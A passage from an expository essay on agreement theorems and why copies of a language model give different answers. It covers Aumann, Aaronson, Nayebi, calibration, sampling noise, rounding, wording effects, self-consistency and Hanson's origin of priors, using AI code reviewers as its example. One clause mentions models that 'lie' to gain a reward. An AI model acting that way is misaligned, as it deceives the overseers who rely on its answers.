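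Even a short conversation is impractical if each message takes too long to compute. If a state of the world consists of 10,000 yes-or-no facts, a Bayesian needs a prior over 2^10,000 states. Aaronson therefore also studies agents with limited computing power. He calls them "Bayesian wannabes", a term from the economist Robin Hanson, who had examined their errors in a different way.

Such agents have to make a real effort to use their evidence, because two agents who ignore it and both answer 1/3 agree without exchanging any messages. Aaronson requires that a referee with unlimited computing power, who knows the true state and reads the whole transcript, be almost unable to tell whether the agents are Bayesians or are only simulating them. He assumes that the agents can calculate the quantity for any fully described state and can draw random states that fit what either agent initially knows.

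Before the conversation, Alice draws many samples of what Bob might know. For each one she draws samples of what Bob would then think she might know, and so on, with one level for every message to come. During the conversation she gives more weight to the samples that fit the messages so far, and averages over them. Sampling leaves small errors, which could change the message she sends if her true estimate lay at the boundary between two possible messages. Both agents therefore add a little random noise to everything they send, which hides errors of that size. With the noise, the limit on the number of messages is 2/(δε²).

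The number of calculations this procedure requires grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶) and does not depend on how much the agents know. For ε = δ = 1/2, meaning agreement to within 0.5 at least half the time, Aaronson's formula gives more than 2^36,864 calculations, a number with about 11,000 digits. Halving ε makes the exponent at least 64 times larger.

Aaronson acknowledges that this is impractical but gives two reasons for optimism. The first methods found for a problem are often very slow and later ones much faster, and he conjectures that the exponent can come down to 1/(δ²ε⁴) or even 1/(δε²). Also, most of the computation goes to samples that turn out not to fit the conversation, so agents who could sample directly from the states that do fit would need far fewer. A language model takes the whole conversation as input, but that does not guarantee that it samples those states accurately.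 Aaronson concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement. His result on messages supports this well, but his result on computation supports it much less, since it leaves open whether any agent has enough computing power for the calculation.

### Approximate common knowledge

Real conversations also fall short of common knowledge, but the closer agents come to it, the less they can disagree. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced common knowledge with common p-belief. An event is common p-belief if both agents give it probability at least p, both give probability at least p to the event that both do so, and so on. They proved that if two agents' posteriors are common p-belief, the posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p), which is 0.10 for p = 0.95.

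Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, improved the limit on how far two opinions can differ to 1 − p, which is 0.05 for p = 0.95, and gave an example that reaches it. In a numerical version, one ticket is drawn from 21 tickets numbered 1 to 21. Alice learns only whether the ticket is number 21, and Bob learns only whether it is number 1. The ticket is number 10, and each of them estimates the probability that it is not number 21. Alice is certain, so her answer is 1. Bob knows only that the ticket is one of the 20 from 2 to 21, so his answer is 19/20, or 0.95. These two opinions are common 0.95-belief, and they differ by exactly 0.05.

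The code reviewers' final answers differ by 0.40. By Neeman's limit, doubt about each other's opinions could explain this gap only if those opinions were not common p-belief for any p above 0.6. That is a lot of doubt for two instances that share a transcript, unless they often ignore the transcript. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* extends results of this kind to conversations in which noise distorts the messages.

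### Agents without a common prior

All of these limits assume a common prior. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) set out a more general framework for agreement between people and AI systems. The version published a year later drops the common prior and considers N agents working on M tasks. Each task has its own quantity to estimate and set of D possible states. The tasks might be objectives such as honesty, harmlessness and privacy. With high probability, the agents must come within ε of each other on all of them. The distance between two priors, ν, is the sum over all states of the absolute difference between the probabilities they assign.

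In that later version, Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves three lower bounds on the number of bits the agents must exchange in the worst case:

| Conversations covered | Bits needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| All conversations | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Conversations that leave the agents' beliefs no further apart than their priors were | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
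| Conversations in which the agents first construct a common prior, and each bit changes the likelihood of a message by at most a fixed factor | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

The first bound is 1,250 times larger for ten agents with fifty tasks than for two agents with one task. Nayebi infers that developers should seek agreement on a short list of objectives rather than try to encode every human value. However, the bounds describe the worst case. Some combination of tasks and priors requires this much communication, but many others may require far less.

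The third bound matters most for persistent disagreement because it includes D, the number of possible states. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million states, and each further fact doubles the number. Aaronson's limit, which assumes a common prior, does not depend on how much the agents know. But once the priors differ, the amount agents must exchange in this class of conversations rises in proportion to the number of states. A common prior therefore does much to keep honest conversations short. Copies of one model have a common prior, which two different models may lack.

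Nayebi also describes a procedure for reaching agreement, which takes a number of messages of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term is the amount of communication needed to reach a common prior, and the second comes from Aaronson's work. The agents announce their estimates until their opinions could all have come from a single prior. Each surprising announcement lets some agent distinguish states it previously could not tell apart, and each agent can do this fewer than D times. The argument assumes that as long as agents disagree, one of them will eventually be surprised, but this can fail when their priors differ. Two agents who have no private information, know each other's priors, and start from 0.8 and 0.3 could repeat these numbers forever without ruling out any states. Aumann's proof does not exclude this lasting disagreement, because it requires a common prior.

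Agents with limited computing power need far more resources to reach agreement. In one example, Nayebi calculates that they would need more resources than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Conversation calibration

A different approach drops the common prior and Bayesian reasoning, and requires only that the agents' probabilities match what happens. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor and a predictive model that discuss one patient a day. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can see things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. They take turns stating a probability until their probabilities are within ε of each other, and then they learn the outcome.

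Conversation calibration requires each party's probabilities to be calibrated separately for each round of the conversation and for each value of the other party's last statement. For example, among all the days on which the doctor says 0.4 and the model replies 0.7 in round three, the outcome must occur 70% of the time. In symbols, if the model speaks in round k, then for every pair of values v and v′,

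Σ (v − yₜ) = 0,

where yₜ is the outcome on day t and the sum runs over the days on which the model says v in round k just after the doctor has said v′. The doctor must meet the same condition in the rounds when the doctor speaks.

If both parties are conversation-calibrated, then over a long enough period they come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, on all but a fraction δ of the days. This is the same formula as Aaronson's, and it holds for the same reason. Suppose the doctor says 0.4 and the model replies 0.7 on 100 days, and the outcome occurs on 70 of them. The doctor's 0.4 has an average squared error of 0.30, and the model's 0.7 has one of 0.21. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the gap between the two predictions. Every round in which they disagree by more than ε therefore reduces the average squared error by more than ε², and the error cannot fall below zero.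 Longer conversations also end in more accurate predictions.

If the parties exchange only recommended actions, and a matching calibration condition holds, the limit falls to 1/(εδ) rounds because the calculation tracks the usefulness of the actions instead of squared error. With ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds instead of 1,000, but ε now measures a loss of usefulness rather than a gap between probabilities.

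The condition is weaker than Bayesian rationality, since any Bayesian with a correct prior meets it. It is also much easier to achieve, because each party has to take account only of its own current number and the other's last one, not the whole conversation. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for turning any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition, regardless of the other party. The maze experiments showed that language models' stated probabilities often need this sort of correction before exchanging them helps.

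The two parties don't need a common prior because both have to match the same outcomes. Suppose that on hundreds of code changes one reviewer puts the probability of a security hole at 0.75 and the other replies 0.35. Holes can't turn up in both 75% and 35% of those changes, so at least one reviewer is miscalibrated, and the company can find out which by counting the holes. But this works only if the company eventually learns the outcomes and has enough cases of the same kind. It may not discover a hole for years, and some questions never get a clear answer. The guarantee also covers a long series of conversations, so it can't show that any particular disagreement is unreasonable.

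### When agreement is also accurate

Agents can agree and still be far from the estimate they would reach by pooling their information, as the two dice players were. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) give a starker example in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*. Alice and Bob each receive a random bit and estimate the probability that their bits differ. Both say 1/2 and agree at once, though they would know the answer if they shared their bits. If they did this every day, they would also be perfectly conversation-calibrated, so calibration does not guarantee that agents who agree are close to the pooled estimate.

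In this case each bit is useful only in combination with the other. Learning Alice's bit doesn't reduce the expected squared error for someone who doesn't know Bob's bit, but reduces it by 1/4 for someone who does. Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement does imply accuracy when information instead has diminishing returns, a condition they call rectangle substitutes. Under this condition, learning Alice's information helps someone who already knows Bob's no more than it helps someone who doesn't, both at the start and after any messages that narrow down what each agent might know.

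Under this condition, if the expected squared gap between the two estimates is at most 4ε, then each estimate's expected squared distance from the pooled one is at most 10ε^(1/3). The cube root makes this guarantee weak at ordinary levels of agreement. If the estimates typically differ by 0.01, the bound is about 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 an agent could get by ignoring all evidence and stating the prior average. To guarantee a typical distance of 0.1 from the pooled estimate, the agents would have to agree to within about 0.00006.

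Diminishing returns also keep agents who come close to agreement fairly close, however long they continue. Without this condition, Bayesians can nearly agree for many rounds and then suddenly diverge. In a dialogue from Aaronson's talk, Alice says that they now agree and can stop, and Bob replies that he no longer agrees, given that she wants to stop.

Frongillo and colleagues also question whether the gap between two probabilities is always the right measure of disagreement. If Alice puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten billion and Bob puts it at one in a hundred, their estimates differ by less than 0.01, yet most people would say the two strongly disagree. The paper extends both Aaronson's limit and the accuracy result to other measures, including KL divergence, under which this gap is large.

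Code review can involve information of either kind. If two instances each read a different log of the same failing test, the second log probably adds less once the first is known, so agreement between the instances is a fairly good sign. But suppose one instance reads the module that writes payment amounts and the other reads the module that processes them. There is a fault only if one module uses cents and the other uses euros. If each instance considers either unit equally likely in the module it hasn't read, both will put the probability of a fault at 0.5, and exchanging probabilities will never change their estimates. If each instead reported which unit its module uses, they would know whether there is a fault.

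## Why do copies of one model give different answers?

The agreement theorems' limits on honest conversation apply to an agent's actual estimate, but a language model's answer is one draw from a distribution. If one of the software company's two copies answers 0.8 and the other answers 0.3, the company can't tell from those two answers whether the copies differ. Copies may answer differently because the software picks words at random, rounding varies between runs, the question was phrased differently, or the copies have read different files. Of these causes, only different files can give a copy private information in Aumann's sense.

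### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, at lower temperatures it favours the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation between a model's answers to one question prediction noise.

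Lowering the temperature removes much of this noise, but often not all. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had models judge the same material repeatedly and measured how often their verdicts flipped. For GPT-4o-mini, the flip rate fell from 13.3% at temperature 1 to 2.8% at temperature 0. For GPT-4.1-mini, it fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and on one of the 29 questions it was still 50% at temperature 0. GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

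### Rounding and server load

At temperature 0, the same weights and the same text should always give the same answer. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this by giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", so from that point the model was continuing different text in the two groups.

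Copies of one model give different answers because of rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Usually this makes no visible difference, but it can change which of two almost tied tokens the model picks. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

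When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same fix to SGLang, a program for running language models.

Rounding can change whether an answer is right as well as how it reads. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One was a small reasoning model, trained to write out long working before it answers. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With a more precise number format, the variation disappeared. The competition has only 30 problems,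 so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point.

Coding agents take many steps, which gives a small difference more chances to grow. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared pairs of identical runs by these agents at temperature 0. With one model, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail, as did 104 of 820 (12.7%) with another. Overall scores can hide these switches. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran each model five times on a project management exam, and overall accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 0.6 points. A score can stay that steady while many answers change, if about as many become right as become wrong. Someone comparing two copies on a single code change therefore needs to know how often individual answers switch.

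The number of people using a server at a given moment has no bearing on whether the payment code is safe. Server load is therefore noise for that question, even though one could argue that it is private information because it is a fact about the world that affects one copy and not the other.

### Wording and order

Rewording a prompt can add further variation. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini produced a distinct text in about 24% of runs when the prompt was repeated exactly and in 57% when it was slightly altered, according to *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026). Different texts may express the same answer, so accuracy is a better test of whether rewording changes the answer. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, that could look up documents before answering. On one set of questions, rewording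 cut its accuracy from 37.0% to 23.8%.

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also affects the answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, took 48 graduate-level science questions with four options each and drew 50 answers for each of three orders, the original and two shuffled ones. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's for only 35%. Both models tended to avoid option D, regardless of its content.

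Not every model is this sensitive on every task. In a test of value judgements in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), eight models gave the same answer to every paraphrase, while people did so about 85% of the time. On a survey question about interest in politics, reversing the order of the options moved people's answers by about 4.4 percentage points, a Mistral model's by 10.6, and those of models from OpenAI and Qwen by half a point or less. An overseer therefore has to measure the effect for each model and task.

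All of these are framing effects, like the different decisions copies make when told that 97 tests passed rather than that 3 failed. They don't come from private information, because the copies have the same facts, or from noise, because repeating one prompt a thousand times won't average them out.

| Source of difference | Its place in the theorem | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Noise | Averaging many answers |
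| Rounding and server load | Noise | Averaging, or software that always adds in the same order |
| Wording and order | Inconsistent response to the same evidence | Identical wording for both copies, or averaging over many wordings |
| Different files or test results | Private information | Exchanging the evidence |
| Instructions to play different roles | Acts like a different prior | Identical instructions |

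### How far apart identical copies can look

Suppose that two copies read the same text and each answers "yes, this change is safe" with probability 0.7. Their single answers differ if the first says yes and the second no, or the reverse. The probability of this is

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

So the copies contradict each other 42% of the time, although they are identical. Konigsberg rightly treats this case as pure noise. If the company instead takes 25 answers from each copy and compares the majority answers, each majority is "yes" about 98% of the time, and the two differ about 3% of the time.

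Majority votes have their own weakness, because they discard the size of the majority. Copies that say yes 55% and 95% of the time will usually produce the same vote, while copies at 55% and 45%, which are much closer, will usually produce opposite votes if the company takes enough samples. If two identical copies say yes exactly 50% of the time, their majorities differ half the time, however many answers the company collects.

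Measuring persistent disagreement therefore requires comparing distributions of answers. If both copies answer yes 70% of the time, their observed shares of yes will differ by less than about 25 percentage points in 19 cases out of 20 with 25 answers from each copy, and by less than about 9 points with 200 answers from each. The same applies to stated probabilities. If a copy's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, two single estimates from identical copies will differ by at least 0.5 (for example, 0.8 and 0.3) about 8% of the time. Averages of 100 estimates from each copy would rarely differ by more than 0.06.

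Wording can hide inside these figures. Imagine that half of all reasonable phrasings of the question lead the model to say yes 90% of the time, and the other half 50% of the time. Two copies that each receive a randomly chosen phrasing will still disagree 42% of the time, because the overall rate of yes is still 70%. To separate the two sources, the company can count yes as 1 and no as 0 and use the rule that

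total variance = average variance within a phrasing + variance between the phrasings' averages.

Here the total is 0.21, of which 0.17 comes from sampling noise and 0.04 from the wording. Collecting more answers to one phrasing reduces only the error from sampling noise. To reduce the error from the wording, the company would also have to vary the phrasing.

When the company pastes one copy's answer into the other's context, the second copy is responding to a single random sample. If the first copy happened to say 0.8 when its average is 0.6, the second copy will be reacting to an unusual answer. Resampling only the final replies would keep that same answer in the context every time, so the company should rerun the whole exchange from the beginning many times.

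### Majority votes and semantic entropy

Researchers were already using repeated answers to get better answers and to estimate how reliable they are. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The method shows the model a few worked examples to get it to write out its reasoning, then samples many solutions to the same problem (40 in the main experiments). It picks the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

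In Wang and colleagues' study, one problem was to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. At temperature 0, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct solutions tend to agree on an answer more than incorrect ones do. On a set of school mathematics problems, choosing the most common answer among the samples raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that the share of samples giving that answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence.

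Voting helps only where the right answer is the most common one. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, a majority vote over 25 independent answers is correct about 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 15% of the time. Voting reduces noise but leaves the model's bias, which is then harder to notice.

Counting votes works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but free text can express one answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, handle this in three steps:

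1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model checks.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c).

The entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C. D has a share of 0.4 and the other three options have 0.2 each, so the entropy is 1.92 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four options. The copies that answer yes 70% of the time have an entropy of 0.88 bits, out of a maximum of 1 for two answers.

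Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy picks out wrong answers. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for an entropy based only on wording.

The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A model asked which protein a certain cancer drug targets might name the right variant in one run and a similar but wrong one in the next. They exclude errors learned from false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases where a model "lies" to gain a reward. All of these can produce the same answer every time, so low entropy is not evidence that a model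 is being honest.

### How well agreement predicts correctness now

Newer results are mixed. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from models in the GPT-4.1 family, 50 for each question. Agreement among the 50 answers only weakly predicted whether the majority was right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 (1 would be perfect). The majority answer from GPT-4.1, the largest model, was right on 48% of all the science questions. It was right on only 52% even when counting just the 77% of science questions where at least 80% of the model's answers agreed.

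GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model. A smaller check, with ten answers to each of 48 questions, gave better results for Claude models, which do reason before answering. When at least 80% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 20% of the time. For the larger Claude Opus 4.7, it was wrong 36% of the time, even though that model's answers agreed more often. These percentages are rough because there were so few questions, but in both families the most consistent model was not the one whose agreement most reliably indicated a correct answer.

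*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. It used the open Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3 both ways on five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, with eight answers per question, and added four other models for comparison. The experiment measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched.

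Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the larger Qwen3 model, the rate of matching rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.61 to 0.74 on the science questions that Ding used. The rate on the science questions would be 0.33 if wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Reasoning may solve the easier problems and leave a different set of errors to compare, but the pattern also held in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning.

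Reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems where fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Spread among the answers still helped predict errors, and the entropy of the eight answers had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 for every model. Agreement was slightly less informative with reasoning on. For the larger Qwen3 model, its AUROC was 0.83 with reasoning and 0.89 without on the four question sets other than the main mathematics one. Weighting the votes by confidence did not significantly beat a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set.

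These figures look far better than Ding's, partly because they measure something else. AUROC measures only how consistently right answers get more agreement than wrong ones. It can be high even when many unanimous answers are wrong, so the company can't use it to judge how much to trust a particular unanimous answer. The company would have to check a sample of unanimous answers on its own kind of code to judge that.

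### Errors that every copy repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats across samples, which are the worst case for any method based on repetition. They call an error self-consistent if the answer at temperature 0 is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with size, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

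Semantic entropy fails to detect self-consistent errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 when the wrong answers were inconsistent and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, when they were self-consistent. Much of that drop follows from how semantic entropy is defined, because 15 matching samples have almost no entropy whether they are right or wrong. Other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. Even a detector trained on the model's internal activity had more trouble with them, which suggests that this activity often contains little sign of the mistake.

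Popular misconceptions are one likely source of errors that copies share. A model that has learned a misconception from its training text can repeat it with very little variation, and every copy has learned the same one. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 (chance is 0.5) for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a false belief.

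If each code reviewer calls a change safe in all 25 of its answers, the company can be nearly certain how this model answers when given this text. The 50 answers are not 50 independent opinions about the code, because they all come from the same model. If the model is wrong about how the payment library handles refunds, another 50 answers would probably repeat the mistake, while a different model might not make it.

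## Can different training justify a lasting disagreement?

A second model that avoids the first one's mistakes will also disagree with it. Suppose the software company trains two models on the same data and changes only the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The first model assigns a probability of 0.8 to a code change opening a security hole, and the second assigns 0.2. Both have the same files, and the gap remains after averaging each model's answers and letting the models exchange them.

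If both models reason well and report honestly, their lasting disagreement must come from different priors, which Aumann's theorem allows. The theorem doesn't settle whether two rational agents may have different priors, a question economists have disputed for decades.

### The dispute over common priors

Harsanyi held that only different information can justify different probabilities. Aumann relied on this view in *Correlated Equilibrium as an expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), where he read "information" broadly enough to include a person's upbringing and genes. In 1976 he had noted that attempts to reconcile opinions seem to presuppose Harsanyi's view. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts see one another's estimates and revise their own. This makes sense if the estimates carry information, but not if the experts just have different innate priors.

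Many economists have a more practical reason for accepting common priors. A theorist who may give each person any prior can explain almost any behaviour. But economists already let people's tastes differ. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why they accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities, when Savage's theory derives both separately for each decision maker. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, adds that letting tastes vary is just as arbitrary as letting priors vary. Defenders of common priors can reply that a probability, unlike a taste, is an estimate of something outside the person and can be better or worse.

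The economist Faruk Gul doubts that the common prior assumption has a clear meaning. His *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), which Hédoin explains, gives two readings of a prior. It might be an opinion that someone held before the evidence arrived, in which case nothing guarantees that two people held the same one. Or it might be a notation for what people believe now, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. In that case, nobody ever held it, and it is hard to see what sharing it would mean.

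Aumann replied in 1998 that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. If agents with the same information always have the same probabilities, and they update by Bayes' rule, then they have a common prior. Hédoin objects that this is close to a tautology, and he is right, because the first assumption is already Harsanyi's view. But Gul's dilemma is less troublesome for language models, because a model does go through a stage before the evidence, when its weights are fixed and its context is empty, and a researcher can ask it questions then.

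Permissivism is the view that the same evidence can permit more than one rational belief. Savage's theory is permissive because it requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other but allows any consistent set of starting probabilities, or prior. Harsanyi thought that principles such as simplicity and indifference could pick out a single rational prior. The principle of indifference treats possibilities as equally likely unless there is a reason to favour one, but the resulting probabilities depend on how the possibilities are listed. The probability of a hole is 1/2 if the list is "hole" and "no hole", but 2/3 if it is "data leak", "forged payment" and "no hole".

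A permissivist could therefore accept both 0.8 and 0.2 as reasonable, but this does not explain why a model should keep whichever number its random seed happened to produce.

### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) asks what an agent can consistently believe about the origin of its prior. Some origins clearly discredit a belief. For example, if someone is certain that fleas sing and then learns that an experimenter altered his brain to give him odd beliefs, he should probably stop believing that fleas sing.

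The standard theory cannot express this kind of reasoning because each agent's prior is the same in every state of the world, so no agent can assign a probability to having had a different one. Hanson therefore enlarges the set of states to pairs (ω, p), where ω is an ordinary state and p = (p₁, p₂, …, p_N) lists each of the N agents' priors. He imagines an earlier version of each agent, a pre-agent, that does not yet know which priors it and the others will receive. The pre-agent's probabilities over the pairs are its pre-prior, written qᵢ for agent i.

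The pre-rationality condition connects an agent's pre-prior to its prior. For every ordinary event E,

qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E).

Under Hanson's condition, if the pre-agent learned who had received which prior, it would give E the same probability as the agent's actual prior does. This only requires each agent's prior to be consistent with that agent's own beliefs about how the prior originated. Hanson does not assume that different agents share a pre-prior.

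Two theorems follow directly from the equation. The right-hand side mentions only agent i's own prior, so the other priors on the left can make no difference. This is Theorem 1: in agent i's pre-prior, once its own prior is known, E is independent of everyone else's prior. Theorem 2 is that E does depend on the agent's own prior, because

qᵢ(E | pᵢ) = pᵢ(E).

An agent must therefore believe that its prior would have given E a different probability only in situations where E really was more or less likely.

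The most important corollary concerns swapping. Suppose agent i thinks E is exactly as likely when it has prior P and agent j has prior P′ as when they have each other's priors:

qᵢ(E | pᵢ = P, pⱼ = P′) = qᵢ(E | pᵢ = P′, pⱼ = P).

By the pre-rationality condition, the left side equals P(E) and the right side equals P′(E), so the two priors assign E the same probability.

Hanson describes two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite or finite, and who attribute the disagreement to their different priors. Neither can then believe that nature was equally likely to have switched their priors whatever the size of the universe. Each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only where a smaller universe was more likely, and that his colleague's prior is related to the size of the universe only as far as it varies with his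 own.

In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a 2018 blog post, Hanson writes that an agent with an unusual prior has to believe "my prior had special origins." This is hard to believe about one's genes. Under Mendel's laws, siblings have the same chance of inheriting a given gene from their parents. Whether someone inherits a gene for optimism therefore doesn't depend on whether optimism is warranted, and a sister's genes are no worse a guide to the truth than one's own. Hanson finds the same problem with attitudes that children copy from adults. If some children are better at extracting information from the culture around them, they differ in information, not in priors.

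Hanson adds background information B to both sides of the condition, so the two theorems and the corollaries hold for an agent that already knows how genes, or random seeds, work. This addresses the objection that a pre-agent existing before all experience would know nothing about genetics and so couldn't reason about where priors come from.

### Two models and two seeds

Hanson's condition shows what the company's first model would have to believe in order to defend its 0.8. Consider only the actual assignment of the two priors and the one with the seeds swapped, and suppose that the two are equally likely. To be pre-rational, the first model needs this pre-prior:

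| Assignment of priors | Hole | No hole |
|---|---|---|
| First model 0.8, second model 0.2 (actual) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| First model 0.2, second model 0.8 (swapped) | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In the top row, a hole has 0.40 of the row's total of 0.50, which is 80%, and in the bottom row it has 20%. The columns imply that the first model had an 80% chance of getting the seed that makes it answer 0.8 if there is a hole, but only a 20% chance if there isn't. The model must therefore believe that the company's choice of seed was connected to a flaw in the payment code, even though that code may not have existed yet.

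The second model needs the same table with its two rows exchanged. Each model has to think that its own seed was a guide to the code and that the other's was not, so they disagree about the origins of their priors as well as about the code. If both instead accept that the company could just as easily have swapped the seeds, whether or not there is a hole, the two rows must be identical, which would require 0.8 to equal 0.2. That is impossible, so neither model is pre-rational as long as their priors differ in this way.

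Pre-rationality does not determine which prior they should adopt. They would satisfy the condition with a shared prior of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.2.

### Data, deliberate choices and training records

The argument works differently if the models had different training data, for example if only the first learned from reports of payment fraud. Hanson would count this as a difference in information, which justifies different initial answers but not continued disagreement. The second model should treat the 0.8 as evidence of what the reports contained, and the first should treat the 0.2 as evidence of what the second learned elsewhere. If they had a common prior before training and met the theorem's other conditions, a long enough exchange would lead them to agree. In practice, a model can't list everything it learned from thousands of documents, so the exchange may end before they reach agreement.

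Aumann's broad reading of "information" does not help justify a disagreement caused by different random seeds in training, because a rational agent would give an irrelevant random number no weight.

A developer's deliberate choices, however, can be connected to the truth. Suppose one developer trained its model to be suspicious after its engineers found that many changes of this kind had holes, while another trained its model to be reassuring because customers liked that. The suspicious model can consistently believe that its prior would have been lower if holes had been rarer, and that the reassuring model's prior did not depend on how common holes were. The reassuring model could keep its 0.2 and remain pre-rational only by disputing this history.

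People can rarely settle a dispute like this, because nobody recorded how they formed their priors. A developer can record the seed, the data, the instructions to the people who rated the model's answers, and the tests it used to choose between versions. Such records could show whether the suspicious model's developer had evidence about security holes. They could also reveal an exception to the argument about seeds. If a developer trains twenty models with different seeds and keeps the one best at finding security holes, the chosen seed is not arbitrary, and that model has some reason to trust its prior more than the prior of a model from a single run.

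Retraining would be a more direct test, but it is expensive for large models. The company could train more models with new seeds, measure how much their estimates vary, and check whether the models that give higher estimates do so mainly for code that turns out to have holes.

Questioning the models is a poor substitute for either method. *Approximately Common Priors* (Lipman, 1995) shows that when agents have different priors that treat the same states as possible, agents with a common prior can match their beliefs about the world, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to any finite level. An overseer who asked only about these beliefs could not tell from the answers whether two models have different priors or different information.

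### Must a coherent agent be pre-rational?

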